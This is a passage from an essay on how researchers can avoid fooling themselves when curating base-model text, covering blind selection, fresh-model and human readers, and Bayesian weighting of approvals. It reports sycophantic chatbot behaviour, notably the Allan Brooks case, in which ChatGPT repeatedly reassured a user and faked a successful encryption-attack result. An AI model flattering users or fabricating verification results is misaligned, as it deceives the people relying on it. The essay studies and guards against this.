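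In *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, Holman, Head and colleagues (2015) compared effect sizes in 83 pairs of similar evolutionary biology studies, one blind and one not. The non-blind study had the larger effect in 53 pairs, and the team estimates that effects were about 27% larger on average without blinding. They also ran a computer search of thousands of papers across the life sciences. Papers without blinding had a higher share of significant results, although an analysis of exact p-values found no clear difference.

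Researchers chose whether to work blind, so those who did may have differed from the others in other ways too. For example, the blind studies in the pairs tended to be larger, averaging about 66 subjects compared with 39 in the non-blind studies, and small studies often exaggerate effects. Holman and colleagues say they can't establish cause.

The trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed avoid most of this problem, because blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome in almost entirely the same patients. The main analysis covers 21 trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the trials tested surgery or other procedures, and most had outcomes that needed judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. The odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome in the treated group with the odds in the control group, and a ratio below 1 suggests that the treatment helps. On average, the unblinded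 odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so a treatment with an odds ratio of 0.80 from blinded assessors would have one of about 0.51 from unblinded assessors.

The unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than the blinded assessors in both groups, 18% fewer in the control group and 35% fewer in the treated group. Curators could be biased in the same way, by being fairly generous to opposing passages and even more generous to supporting ones, and they would not remember treating any passage unfairly.

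### Why a larger study found no difference

A much larger study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), found no average effect. The study, known as MetaBLIND, compared trials with and without blinding within 142 meta-analyses, which pool trials on the same medical question, and covered 1,153 trials in total. In the 397 trials (46 meta-analyses) used to study assessors judging subjective outcomes, the ratio of unblinded to blinded odds ratios was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18). Bias did not clearly increase with more subjective outcomes. Hróbjartsson was also a senior member of this team, which reported being surprised by the result.

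Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two assessments within each trial, while MetaBLIND compared different trials, which can differ in many ways besides blinding. Moustgaard and colleagues give an example of how such differences could hide a real bias. Trials that imitate everyday practice may be less likely to use blinding, and may also find smaller benefits because patients don't follow the treatment closely. The smaller benefits would offset the exaggeration from unblinded assessors. Mistakes about which trials were blind would also push the ratio towards 1.

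The results also conflict less than they seem to, because both intervals include every ratio from 0.86 to 0.96, so a modest average exaggeration would fit both studies. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled three reviews of within-trial comparisons, covering 83 trials, and found a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92).

Comparing different trials doesn't always hide the effect of blinding assessors, though. Pitre and colleagues pooled 12 studies that made such comparisons and got a ratio of 0.82, with low certainty. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, an earlier review, pooled four and got 1.01, but it mixed objective and subjective outcomes. A later study of 858 trials, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, also found no effect, with a ratio of 1.00. It studied side effects, where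 it is less obvious which result an assessor would hope for.

The within-trial results are probably the better guide to how knowledge affects a judge, because they hold nearly everything else constant. But few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and those that do may be unusual. MetaBLIND is a good reason not to expect a large bias everywhere, though Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding where feasible.

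An average also combines neutral assessors with committed ones. Hróbjartsson and colleagues expect much more bias than their average when assessors have strong expectations, and they advise against using 36% as a correction factor. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper on animal behaviour research, lists conditions that make observations prone to bias, including a vaguely defined variable, subjective assessment and an observer with an interest in the result. A curator picking "the best" of six passages about their own theory meets all three. Blinding should therefore help curators at least as much as it helps the average medical assessor, but nobody has measured how much it helps them.

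### Blind analysis in physics and psychology

Medical assessors only record an outcome, whereas a curator also decides what happens next. Blind analysis is closer to curation in this respect, because analysts make many successive decisions that can each depend on how the results look.

MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, urge other sciences to adopt blind analysis. They think hiding the results also helps people consider the opposite of what they expect and exposes them to patterns they weren't looking for. Both would be useful to someone exploring ideas. They say researchers still need to test how well different blinding methods work.

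Blind analysis has become widely used in physics, according to Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, but there is surprisingly little proof that bias affected earlier measurements. The paper describes the evidence as "at least circumstantial". Physicists seem to have adopted blind analysis mainly because it takes little effort compared with the experiment and the danger of bias is obvious.

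In the version for psychology described in Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, one person, the data manager, alters the data, and another, the analyst, chooses a method before learning the result. Unlike someone following a preregistered plan, the analyst can respond to surprises in the data, as long as the outcome stays hidden. This suits a Loom project, where nobody can plan 30 choices in advance. The program acts as data manager, and the selector can follow an unexpected branch without knowing whether it supports the claim.

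Blinding also makes it harder to stop collecting data at a convenient moment. Holman and colleagues point out that researchers who don't know which sample is which can't stop as soon as the result becomes significant. Likewise, a blinded selector has no reason to request another batch when the first six siblings all go against the claim.

### Using a model to select

A model can read thousands of sibling continuations without fatigue, and it has no stake in the curator's theory. Its selections may still favor what the curator appears to want. A curator who writes "my theory is that agreeable models miss errors; pick the best continuation" has revealed which continuations would support the theory.

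Adding "ignore my theory" to the prompt is a poor solution. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two chat models 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions of each decision mentioned the person's race and gender, and one left them out. An instruction worked well if it brought the model's answer close to the one it gave without those facts. The table shows the average distance between the two answers, in logits. A difference of one logit multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7.

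| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Read a version without them, then answer from that alone | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. Most reduced the models' average preference for particular groups, but they changed individual decisions unpredictably. In the last row, which is the most relevant to curators, the model had a clean version of the text, but the original was still earlier in the conversation and affected the answer.

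Sending the clean version to a copy of the model in a new conversation worked. The first model usually adopted the copy's answer after receiving it. Its answers were then closer to the blinded ones than when it had no instruction, and they no longer significantly favoured any group.

Christian and Mazor also tested 60 disputes, such as two roommates arguing about cleaning. The model always read both sides in full, and only the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. Labelling a position as the user's raised GPT-4.1's support for it by an average of 9.34 logits, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it significantly biased against the user. A model selecting passages with that instruction might reject good ones because they agree with the curator.

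In the disputes, a blinded copy's answer reduced the bias but did not remove it. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly siding with the user. A curator can avoid this by using the blinded copy's choice without having an informed model review it.

Models were also unreliable at removing the revealing facts. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never named either in its messages to the copy, but 33% of those messages still used gendered pronouns, as did 78% of Qwen's. Redaction by a model therefore needs checking, at least on a sample.

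For the invented project, the selecting model should get a new conversation at every branch point, containing only the criterion, the last sentence or two, and the six siblings with scrambled names. The program should ask twice, with the siblings in a different order each time, and choose at random between the two answers if they differ. Both models that Christian and Mazor tested are far behind today's best, and newer ones may be more reliable at ignoring things when told to. Leaving the claim out is still easier than finding out whether a particular model can disregard it.

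A selecting model might also favour text like its own. This gives no author an advantage when all the siblings come from one base model, but it could if the curator has rewritten one of them or mixed in passages from another model. A selector trained on similar text to the base model may also prefer the most conventional sibling. If the curator holds the conventional view, the essay will drift towards it without anyone intending it to. Using a selector from a different developer may reduce the problem.

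### Whether outsiders throw away the best material

Experienced curators will object that choosing is the skilled part of the work. janus sometimes generates a hundred continuations to find one worth keeping, and can't necessarily write down why it is. An outsider with a one-sentence criterion might reject a strange passage that would have led somewhere new. In the example, Ana and Ben would never keep an odd metaphor, even a fruitful one.

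This objection is right for exploration but weaker once the curator wants to cite the text as support, because a curator's feeling that they chose for quality doesn't show that they did. Blinding also doesn't have to remove skill. The blinded assessors in medical trials didn't know who had received the treatment, but they could still use their training. Likewise, a curator who selects from shuffled trees with scrambled names can still use whatever feel they have for good text.

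As a compromise, the curator can shortlist three of the six siblings and let the program pick one at random. This keeps out anything the curator considers hopeless and limits the curator's influence to one bit per branch point instead of 2.58. If one continuation in ten supports the claim, a curator determined to find support would get about six supporting passages in 30, compared with 14 under free choice and three with no selection. The protection weakens as the text becomes more slanted towards the claim, because three supporting siblings in a batch are enough to fill the shortlist.

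To test the curator's skill, the curator and an outsider each grow trees from the same opening, and a third person who doesn't know who grew which tree counts the distinct, checkable ideas in each. If the curator's trees contain many more, having the outsider select loses too many ideas, and the shortlist is probably the better choice. If there is no difference, the case for leaving the choice to the curator is weak. The comparison needs a good number of trees, since one lucky branch could otherwise decide it.

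### Every choice, or only a final sample

Blinding every choice takes time. Six continuations of about 75 words each take about two minutes to read, so one person needs about an hour for 30 branch points, and two people need two hours between them. That is reasonable for an essay somebody intends to cite but impractical for a tree of 10,000 pages. Even in a small project, the curator has to wait for a colleague before generating the next batch. Using a model instead of a colleague removes most of the delay.

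If the curator chooses freely, having a blinded colleague check a sample at the end can detect bias but can't undo it. The review *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analysis can reliably correct for bias that unblinded people have introduced. The problem is worse in a tree, because a blinded colleague who checks the later branch points has to choose among siblings that the curator's earlier choices have already slanted.

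Small checks also miss a lot. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against validating unblinded assessments with a blinded subsample, because such comparisons have too little statistical power. In the earlier example, the researcher alone picked a supporting passage at nine of the 30 branch points. A colleague who rechecked five branch points at random would find at most one of those nine about half the time, and would then probably report no problem. It is better to recheck all 30.

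If there is time to blind only some of the choices, the first ten or so are the most valuable to blind, since they shape everything after them. The curator can then make the remaining choices, but the write-up should include the point where blinding stopped. Blinding the early choices prevents the curator from steering the essay towards the claim at the start, but not later.

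## Giving the idea to people who saw none of the generation

Even if other people made every choice, the researcher has still spent weeks with a persuasive essay. As a last safeguard, the researcher writes the idea down in a few plain sentences, without the essay, and asks readers who saw none of the generated text whether the idea is true. These readers can be colleagues, strangers who know the subject, or new instances of a language model.

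Outside opinions are valuable partly because authors overrate their own work. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that authors who submitted papers to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021 typically estimated a 70% chance of acceptance. The conference accepted about 26% of submissions.

The researcher restates the claim in their own words, as something that could turn out to be false. They leave out the generated prose, how they found the idea, and who favours it. Before sending anything, they list the readers and write down how much each possible answer will count. Each reader then gives the most serious error they can find and a probability that the claim is true.

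Some researchers won't be able to state the claim without borrowing the essay's phrases. In that case, the phrasing may have been all that made the claim convincing.

### A note for the invented project

The researcher with the essay about agreeable models could send this:

> Claim: after extra training to agree with its users, a language model finds at least 10% fewer of the errors in a set of mathematical proofs than it did before. Nobody tells the model who wrote the proofs.
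>
> 1. What is the strongest reason to think the claim is false?
> 2. How likely is the claim to be true, from 0 to 100%?
> 3. Do you know of any work that already shows whether the claim is true?
> 4. Did you discuss the claim with anyone, or with a language model, before answering? If so, with whom, or with which model?

The note includes a sentence about who wrote the proofs because of a suggestion in the opposing tree that agreeable models might notice errors but not mention them to a proud author. It omits the 180 continuations because they might impress a reader.

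A colleague who receives a claim from the researcher will guess that the researcher favours it. Someone else can send the claim instead, or the researcher can list it with three or four others, including some the researcher doubts.

Leaving out the generated prose matters especially when the reader is a model. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers accepted 78% of model-written papers and 49% of human-written papers. The model-written papers may have been better, so the gap alone doesn't prove bias, but a researcher who sends no generated prose avoids that risk.

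A model's response also depends on whose idea it is. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with wrong opinions much more often when the prompt said "I believe" than when it said "They believe". The believer's claimed expertise made no real difference. Hiding the owner doesn't fully solve the problem, because models also adopt claims that the prompt attributes to other sources, and they side with a seemingly reliable source over the user more often than not, according to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). Writing "a recent paper argues that" could therefore do as much harm as "I think".

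A simple check is to give one fresh instance the note above and another a note with the opposite claim, that the model finds more than 90% as many errors as before. The probabilities the two instances assign to their claims should add up to about 100%. If they are 70% and 65%, the instances are partly agreeing with whatever claim they are given.

### Asking a fresh model first

Starting a new conversation with a language model takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to try one before taking up anybody's time. In September 2025, a researcher who writes as eggsyntax posted *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* on the forum LessWrong. It gives a protocol for doing this to people who think they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help.

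Researchers first choose a leading model with which they have never discussed the idea. Ideally they open a new account; otherwise, they turn off memory and all personalisation. Before seeing the answer, they decide how much weight to give it. They then attach a document with the main points and the evidence, and paste in a fixed prompt. They use the prompt to ask how valid and novel the project is, whether the maths is correct, and whether this is real research or somebody being fooled. They also ask the model to consider several hypotheses and give each a probability. Nothing in the prompt suggests that the user did the work.

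eggsyntax warns people not to take a critical answer back to the chatbot that helped with the idea, because it will probably talk them out of the criticism. A long discussion with the new model is risky too, since it may start agreeing once it is clear what the user wants to hear. A curator can make the first mistake by pasting the criticism into the tree. After thirty passages in favour of the claim, the base model will most likely continue with a rebuttal.

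There is little evidence for the protocol. eggsyntax had tried the prompt on one real case and then, at a commenter's suggestion, on three posts that LessWrong had rejected. Two models judged each post, and both rated the scientific validity of two posts as low or close to it. The third post was a jargon-heavy plan for building general AI. GPT-5 Thinking described it as measured, while Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the components but found no support for the claim that combining them would produce general intelligence. eggsyntax thought these verdicts were fairly reasonable.

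Moderators had already rejected every post in the trial, so it couldn't show whether the prompt correctly identifies good ideas. A prompt that rejected everything would have looked at least as accurate.

Readers of the post ran their own tests, with mixed results. One submitted a draft, deliberately written in the style of a crank, arguing that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly from a fresh account, GPT-5 Thinking was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the commenter's own opinion. eggsyntax was already planning to stop recommending Gemini because of this kind of praise. Another commenter had GPT-5 Pro compare several essays, including two well-known ones, with a long text that the commenter called "AI slop", and GPT-5 Pro ranked that text first. GPT-5 Pro had also produced the text's latest revisions, so a model may not judge its own work independently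 even in a new conversation.

### The case of Allan Brooks

The best-documented example of a fresh model changing someone's mind comes from *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a New York Times investigation from August 2025 that the news site DT Next republished. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days. He came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. He had doubts and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, but it reassured him every time.

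Brooks then described the work to Gemini, which he used at his job. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT, and after a long exchange it wrote that the discovery was false.

The reporters also tested whether Gemini was simply the better judge. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the middle of Brooks's conversation, each with fewer than 20 messages of context, and asked for the next reply. At every point tested, both models encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. Starting a new conversation therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of chatbot.

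This case shows that fifty checks inside a conversation can all fail, and that one check outside it can succeed. It can't show how often the outside check works. Experts had ignored Brooks's messages for weeks, so he may already have been ready for bad news. Reporters are also unlikely to hear from people whose second chatbot agreed with the first, since many of them presumably still believe in their discoveries. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites a count of almost 300 such spirals by the Human Line Project, but a count of people who were fooled doesn't reveal how many fresh checks failed. (Brooks is now suing OpenAI, according to Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*.)

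### Systematic tests of fresh conversations

No study seems to have given models the same false idea both in a new conversation and after a long collaboration, and then measured whether the people involved changed their minds. Several studies come close to testing parts of this.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 stretches of real conversation to newer models and scored the replies. The conversations came from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Longer histories generally made the replies worse. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies, such as endorsing a false belief, by about 4 percentage points, even after controlling for how often the earlier replies had done the same. Longer histories had no clear effect on sycophancy. Most of the test items already included some history, so the result supports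 keeping conversations short more than it supports starting again with no history.

Earlier chats may still influence a new one if the service stores memories of them. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) created conversations in which a simulated user held a misconception, then asked models a related question. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's mistaken answer. GPT-5.2 switched on about 6% of moral questions when given the whole earlier conversation, and on 18% to 41% when given notes stored by one of three commercial memory systems instead. On science and medical questions, it switched about 1% of the time with the full conversation and 3% to 4% with the stored notes.

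Bensal and colleagues think the main reason is that memory systems tend to save the user's misconception and lose the correction that followed. If so, a curator who has discussed an idea with an assistant for weeks should assume that a new chat on the same account is already biased towards it.

Real users' conversation histories have a similar effect on some models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of conversations from each of 38 people. Adding a memory profile based on them made personal advice more agreeable by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4. It made no significant difference to GPT 5.1, so the problem may be fixable. But turning memory off is easier than finding out which models are still affected.

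### How well experts judge untested ideas

A fresh reader has no reason to favour the claim, but may still misjudge it. The most relevant research compares ideas from language models with ideas from people.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers in natural language processing each wrote a proposal, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. The team used a model to rewrite all the proposals in one style. In a small check, experts trying to tell the human ideas from the model's were right only half the time. Then 79 experts reviewed the proposals blind. They gave the model's ideas an average novelty score of 5.6 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.8.

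The reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two groups and used one group's scores to predict which ideas the other placed in the top or bottom quarter. The predictions were 56% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and barely with feasibility (0.10). A curator who asks "what do you think of this?" will probably learn whether the idea is exciting, so in the note the curator asks for an error and a probability instead.

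*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the follow-up study, tested whether the ratings predicted how well the ideas would work in practice. It randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying them out. New reviewers then judged the finished projects blind. The table shows the average scores out of ten.

| | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
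|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The model's ideas lost their lead on every measure. They finished slightly behind the human ideas, but there were so few projects that this difference could be chance. Reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed the experiments would work. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the earlier reviewers had overlooked.

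Selection may explain part of the drop. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and a model ranked them to find the most promising. Most of the human writers came up with a single idea for the study. Ideas selected for looking promising will tend to look better than they are. An idea that survived 30 rounds of curation has also been selected for how good it looks, so even blind, qualified, neutral readers may overrate it.

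Across the 43 ideas, the scores before and after barely correlated, so there is little sign here that a high rating beforehand predicts a good result. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 among the model's 24 ideas and 0.16 among the 19 human ones. Samples this small can't rule out a moderate relationship, and noisy reviews at both stages would hide some of it.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts which of two methods had scored better on a set of benchmarks, a narrower question with a definite answer. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, only slightly above the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

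Models without special training did no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 past comparisons got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right and 77% of a larger set. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that similarly trained small models can match or beat leading general models. These results suggest that a model trained on the outcomes of real experiments could be a better fresh reader than an ordinary chatbot, at least for benchmark questions. However, today's general models are much more capable than those in the 2024 and 2025 studies and may judge ideas better.

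People disagree even about finished papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes how the organisers of the 2014 NeurIPS conference sent 170 submissions to two separate committees. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with 35% if both had decided at random. A committee accepted 49% of the papers that the other accepted and 15% of those that the other rejected.

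Each of those committees had at least three reviewers, a complete paper with results, and a reply from the authors. One colleague with a short note has much less to go on. In 24 cases the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous, so a few confident readers can agree and still be wrong.

### What an approval is worth

Most new ideas are false, so suppose that the claim has a 5% chance of being true before anyone reads it. Suppose also that a fresh reader approves 70% of true ideas and 20% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability after one approval is

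(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 16%

The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| Answers | Probability that the idea is true |
|---|---|
| None yet | 5% |
| One reader approves | 16% |
| Two independent readers approve | 39% |
| One reader rejects | 2% |
| Two readers reject, then a third approves | 2.5% |

The researcher should fill in a table like this before sending the note. Someone who plans to take encouragement from approval and ignore rejection can only become more confident, whatever the readers think.

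A researcher can easily get an approval by asking enough people. If each reader has a 20% chance of approving a false idea, and the researcher asks up to five readers and stops when one approves, a false idea will pass 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). A true idea will almost always pass, so an approval obtained this way raises the probability that the idea is true only from 5% to 7%. With language models, the researcher can ask fifty instances in a few minutes and report the most favorable answer. As with continuations, the researcher should fix the number in advance, and should report every answer and how many people never replied.

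The 70% and 20% are assumptions, and the studies above suggest that they overstate the readers' accuracy. If a reader approves 55% of true ideas and 45% of false ones, one approval raises the probability from 5% to 6%. Readers may be better at spotting a mistake in an argument than at predicting an experiment's result, but there is no good measurement of either skill for claims like this one. The researcher can roughly estimate the readers' accuracy by adding a few claims to the list whose truth the researcher knows but the readers probably don't.

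### Readers who share the same mistakes

The 39% for two approvals depends on the readers' errors being independent. If the second reader repeats the first one's verdict half the time, perhaps because the two have talked, two approvals give only 21%. If the second reader always repeats it, they give 16%, the same as one approval.

Colleagues in the same group often share a curator's views and may be the source of them. Friends are even worse at judging the idea independently. When Brooks sent his best friend of 20 years a screenshot, the friend replied "You might be onto something!", and he and others in their circle were soon caught up in the story. They hadn't talked to the chatbot, but they heard about the discovery from someone who was thrilled by it, and none of them could check the mathematics. A better reader knows the subject, works somewhere else, and has nothing to lose by rejecting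 the idea.

Readers can also lose their independence by asking the same model. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an analysis that flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference, as entirely AI-generated. If three colleagues paste the note into the same chatbot and send back what it says, their replies amount to one opinion. This is why the note includes a question about language models. Using models from different companies only partly solves the problem, because they can share biases.

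A reader who knows that the researcher wants harsh criticism may give it regardless of what they think, and such criticism is worth little more than the role-played dissent in an opposing tree.

### Good ideas that readers reject

At the assumed rates, a reader rejects 30% of true ideas, and some of those will be the most original. One commenter on eggsyntax's post argued that a scientific breakthrough, like a successful start-up, often begins with an idea that looks stupid but isn't. The commenter suspected that models are lenient with ideas that merely sound clever but not with ideas that sound stupid. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that, compared with experts, model reviewers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. A fresh model may therefore be reasonable for finding errors but poor for deciding whether an idea is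 interesting.

This is a good reason to keep a rejected idea on file but a weak reason to believe it, since only 2% of the rejected ideas in the table are true. The reader's comments matter more than the verdict. If a reader writes "Agreeable models write shorter answers, so they would list fewer errors anyway", the researcher can fix that flaw by changing the experiment. "I don't buy it" gives the researcher nothing to fix, and if the experiment takes an afternoon, they may as well run it. If it takes a year, two rejections from people who know the field are a sensible reason to do something else.

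Readers' time also limits how many ideas anyone can check this way. Reviewers in the 2024 study took an average of 32 minutes per proposal, so two reviews of each of ten ideas would take nearly eleven hours. A curator with a base model can produce ten ideas in a morning. The note is much shorter than those proposals, but finding the strongest objection to it still takes thought. A reader who has helped repair a claim also has a stake in the new version and can no longer judge it fresh. It is therefore best to save human readers for claims that have survived review by a fresh model and that the researcher would actually spend money testing.

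### Why an experiment or a proof check outranks any reader

Running an experiment gives a result that a reader could only predict. Suppose the researcher trains an agreeable model and counts the errors it finds in proofs, using a test that detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. A positive result raises the probability that the claim is true from 5% to 46%, more than two independent approvals would. A second positive result, with new proofs and a newly trained model, raises it to 93%. Adding readers is less effective because eventually they will all have read the same papers and asked the same chatbots.

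If readers disagree with the result of a well-run experiment, researchers should trust the experiment. Readers are still useful beforehand, when any flaw they find in the design is easy to correct. eggsyntax likewise treats the fresh model as the quick first step and a preregistered experiment as the more important one. A commenter objected that plenty of good science is done without an experiment or even a hypothesis. eggsyntax largely agreed but left the advice unchanged, because people who have fooled themselves would assume they were the exception.

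In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can settle whether a formal proof is valid by verifying each step, however the author found the proof. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes cases in which AI systems propose a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with hardly any human help. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author says it means, but this is much easier for a reader than judging the whole argument.

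The researcher also needs to make sure that the check took place. When Brooks asked ChatGPT for proof, it began by writing real programs, but when they made little progress it faked a success and reported that a simulated attack on standard encryption had worked. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the reporters, said that language models asked for code to verify something will often "cheat like crazy". Brooks couldn't tell the faked result from a real one. Somebody who can should run the code on their own computer and look at the output, rather than leaving this to the model that came up with the idea.

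## Combining the safeguards in one project and testing whether they work

Each of the five safeguards misses some of the ways researchers can confirm their own ideas, so a high-stakes project may need several. The table shows what each does about six common faults. The entries are inferred from how the procedures work, because nobody has tested most of the procedures on curators.

| Fault | Fixed prompts and rules | Full log | Opposing text | Blind or outside selection | Fresh readers |
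|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing agreeable siblings | Prevents | Reveals | Misses | Prevents | Misses |
| Rewording prompts until they agree | Prevents | Reveals | Reveals | Misses | Misses |
| Steering that builds up over a session | Prevents | Reveals | Misses | Prevents | Misses |
| Never trying a rival framing | Misses | Reveals | Prevents | Misses | Reveals |
| Mistaking fluent text for evidence | Misses | Misses | Reveals | Misses | Reveals |
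| Asking readers until one approves | Prevents | Reveals | Misses | Misses | Misses |

Fixed rules protect only the registered test, and only if the researcher selects nothing in it and has fixed the number of readers. A log helps only if it includes abandoned prompts and every request to a reader, and if someone reads it. Blind selection prevents steering only if it starts at the first branch point.

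None of the five safeguards prevents a researcher from mistaking fluent text for evidence. At best, reading an equally fluent essay for the opposing view may show them that the fluency had persuaded them.

A log and an opposing tree together reveal all six faults, and one person can manage both, so they are a sensible core for a small project.

### Whether safeguards add up

The closest test of combined safeguards concerns automated social science. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 run complete studies on four datasets, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. The model did everything in 100 of the 200 main runs. In the other 100, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the question, the method and the decision to publish. The person approved the question and method before seeing any estimates,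 so the software enforced a kind of preregistration. Three expert reviewers found critical failures in 72 of the unrestricted runs and 16 of the restricted ones.

A further 80 runs tested the two safeguards together and separately, with 20 runs in each condition. Four runs failed with both safeguards, seven with only the fixed code, nine with only human approval, and fourteen with neither. Two safeguards seem to work better than one, although the difference between four and seven failures could easily be due to chance.

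The 16% failure rate also makes the restricted runs look better than they were, because Zhu and colleagues counted a justified refusal to publish as a success. The reviewers judged that 35 of the 100 restricted runs had no credible way to establish cause, so at least 19 runs had this weakness without counting as failures. A person probably stopped most of them. Someone who refused to publish anything would have had no failures on this measure, and the study can't show how many sound results the approvals blocked.

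Other experiments have combined several methods in one training session. Sellier and colleagues (2019) used a game to give business students a warning about confirmation bias, an explanation of the direction in which it skews judgment, feedback and coaching. On a business case, trained students were 19% less likely to choose the inferior solution that seemed to confirm their hypothesis. The course schedule, rather than random assignment, determined who trained first.

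Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, gave 71 government risk analysts and 118 students about 40 minutes of training. Both groups showed less bias afterwards, but the study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. Even after training, the analysts gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions. Training may help curators, but they would still need the other safeguards.

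### The invented project from start to finish

The researcher with the essay about agreeable models could use all five safeguards in this order.

| Step | Researcher's hours | Other people's hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the idea, how likely it seems, and who will audit the log | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2. Explore freely with the log running, over 30 branch points | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Write three matched openings, and have a colleague select blind from the shuffled trees | 1 | 1 |
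| 4. Turn the best objections into checks | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Have two raters mark the 180 continuations from step 2, and the auditor compare their marks with the choices | 0 | 3.5 |
| 6. Have a rater check 200 uncurated runs | 0 | 3.3 |
| 7. Send a plain note to a fresh model, then to two people | 1 | 1 |
| 8. Register the experiment | 3 | 0 |
| 9. Run the experiment, then write it up with the counts and any departures from the plan | 1, plus the experiment | 0 |

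The safeguards take about 16 hours, not counting the exploration and the experiment. Rating 180 continuations at 30 seconds each takes 90 minutes per rater, and skimming 200 runs for the claim at a minute each takes 200 minutes. Most of the other figures are rough guesses.

The researcher can often skip steps 5 and 6, which make up over 40% of the cost. They matter if the write-up uses the generated text as support, for instance by saying that the model "kept coming back to" the idea. If the paper reports only the experiment, readers don't need to know how often the base model's output agreed with the idea.

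The readers come before the registration because design flaws are still easy to fix at that point. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* notes that a thorough plan makes researchers think harder about the design, and recommends templates and checklists to limit the extra work. It also suggests including analysis code and a mock dataset. Preparing these would take up much of the three hours in step 8.

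Finding enough people may be harder than finding the time. The project needs a selector, two raters, an auditor and two readers. Anyone who has selected or rated the generated text has already seen it and can't serve as a fresh reader, so a small research group may have to look for readers elsewhere.

### A minimum version for one person

A curator working alone can get some protection in about 75 minutes:

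1. Before generating anything, write down the idea and how likely it seems (5 minutes).
2. Save every branch, and export a copy of the tree after each session (5 minutes).
3. Grow two more trees of ten branch points each, from one opening that rejects the idea and one that leaves it open (40 minutes).
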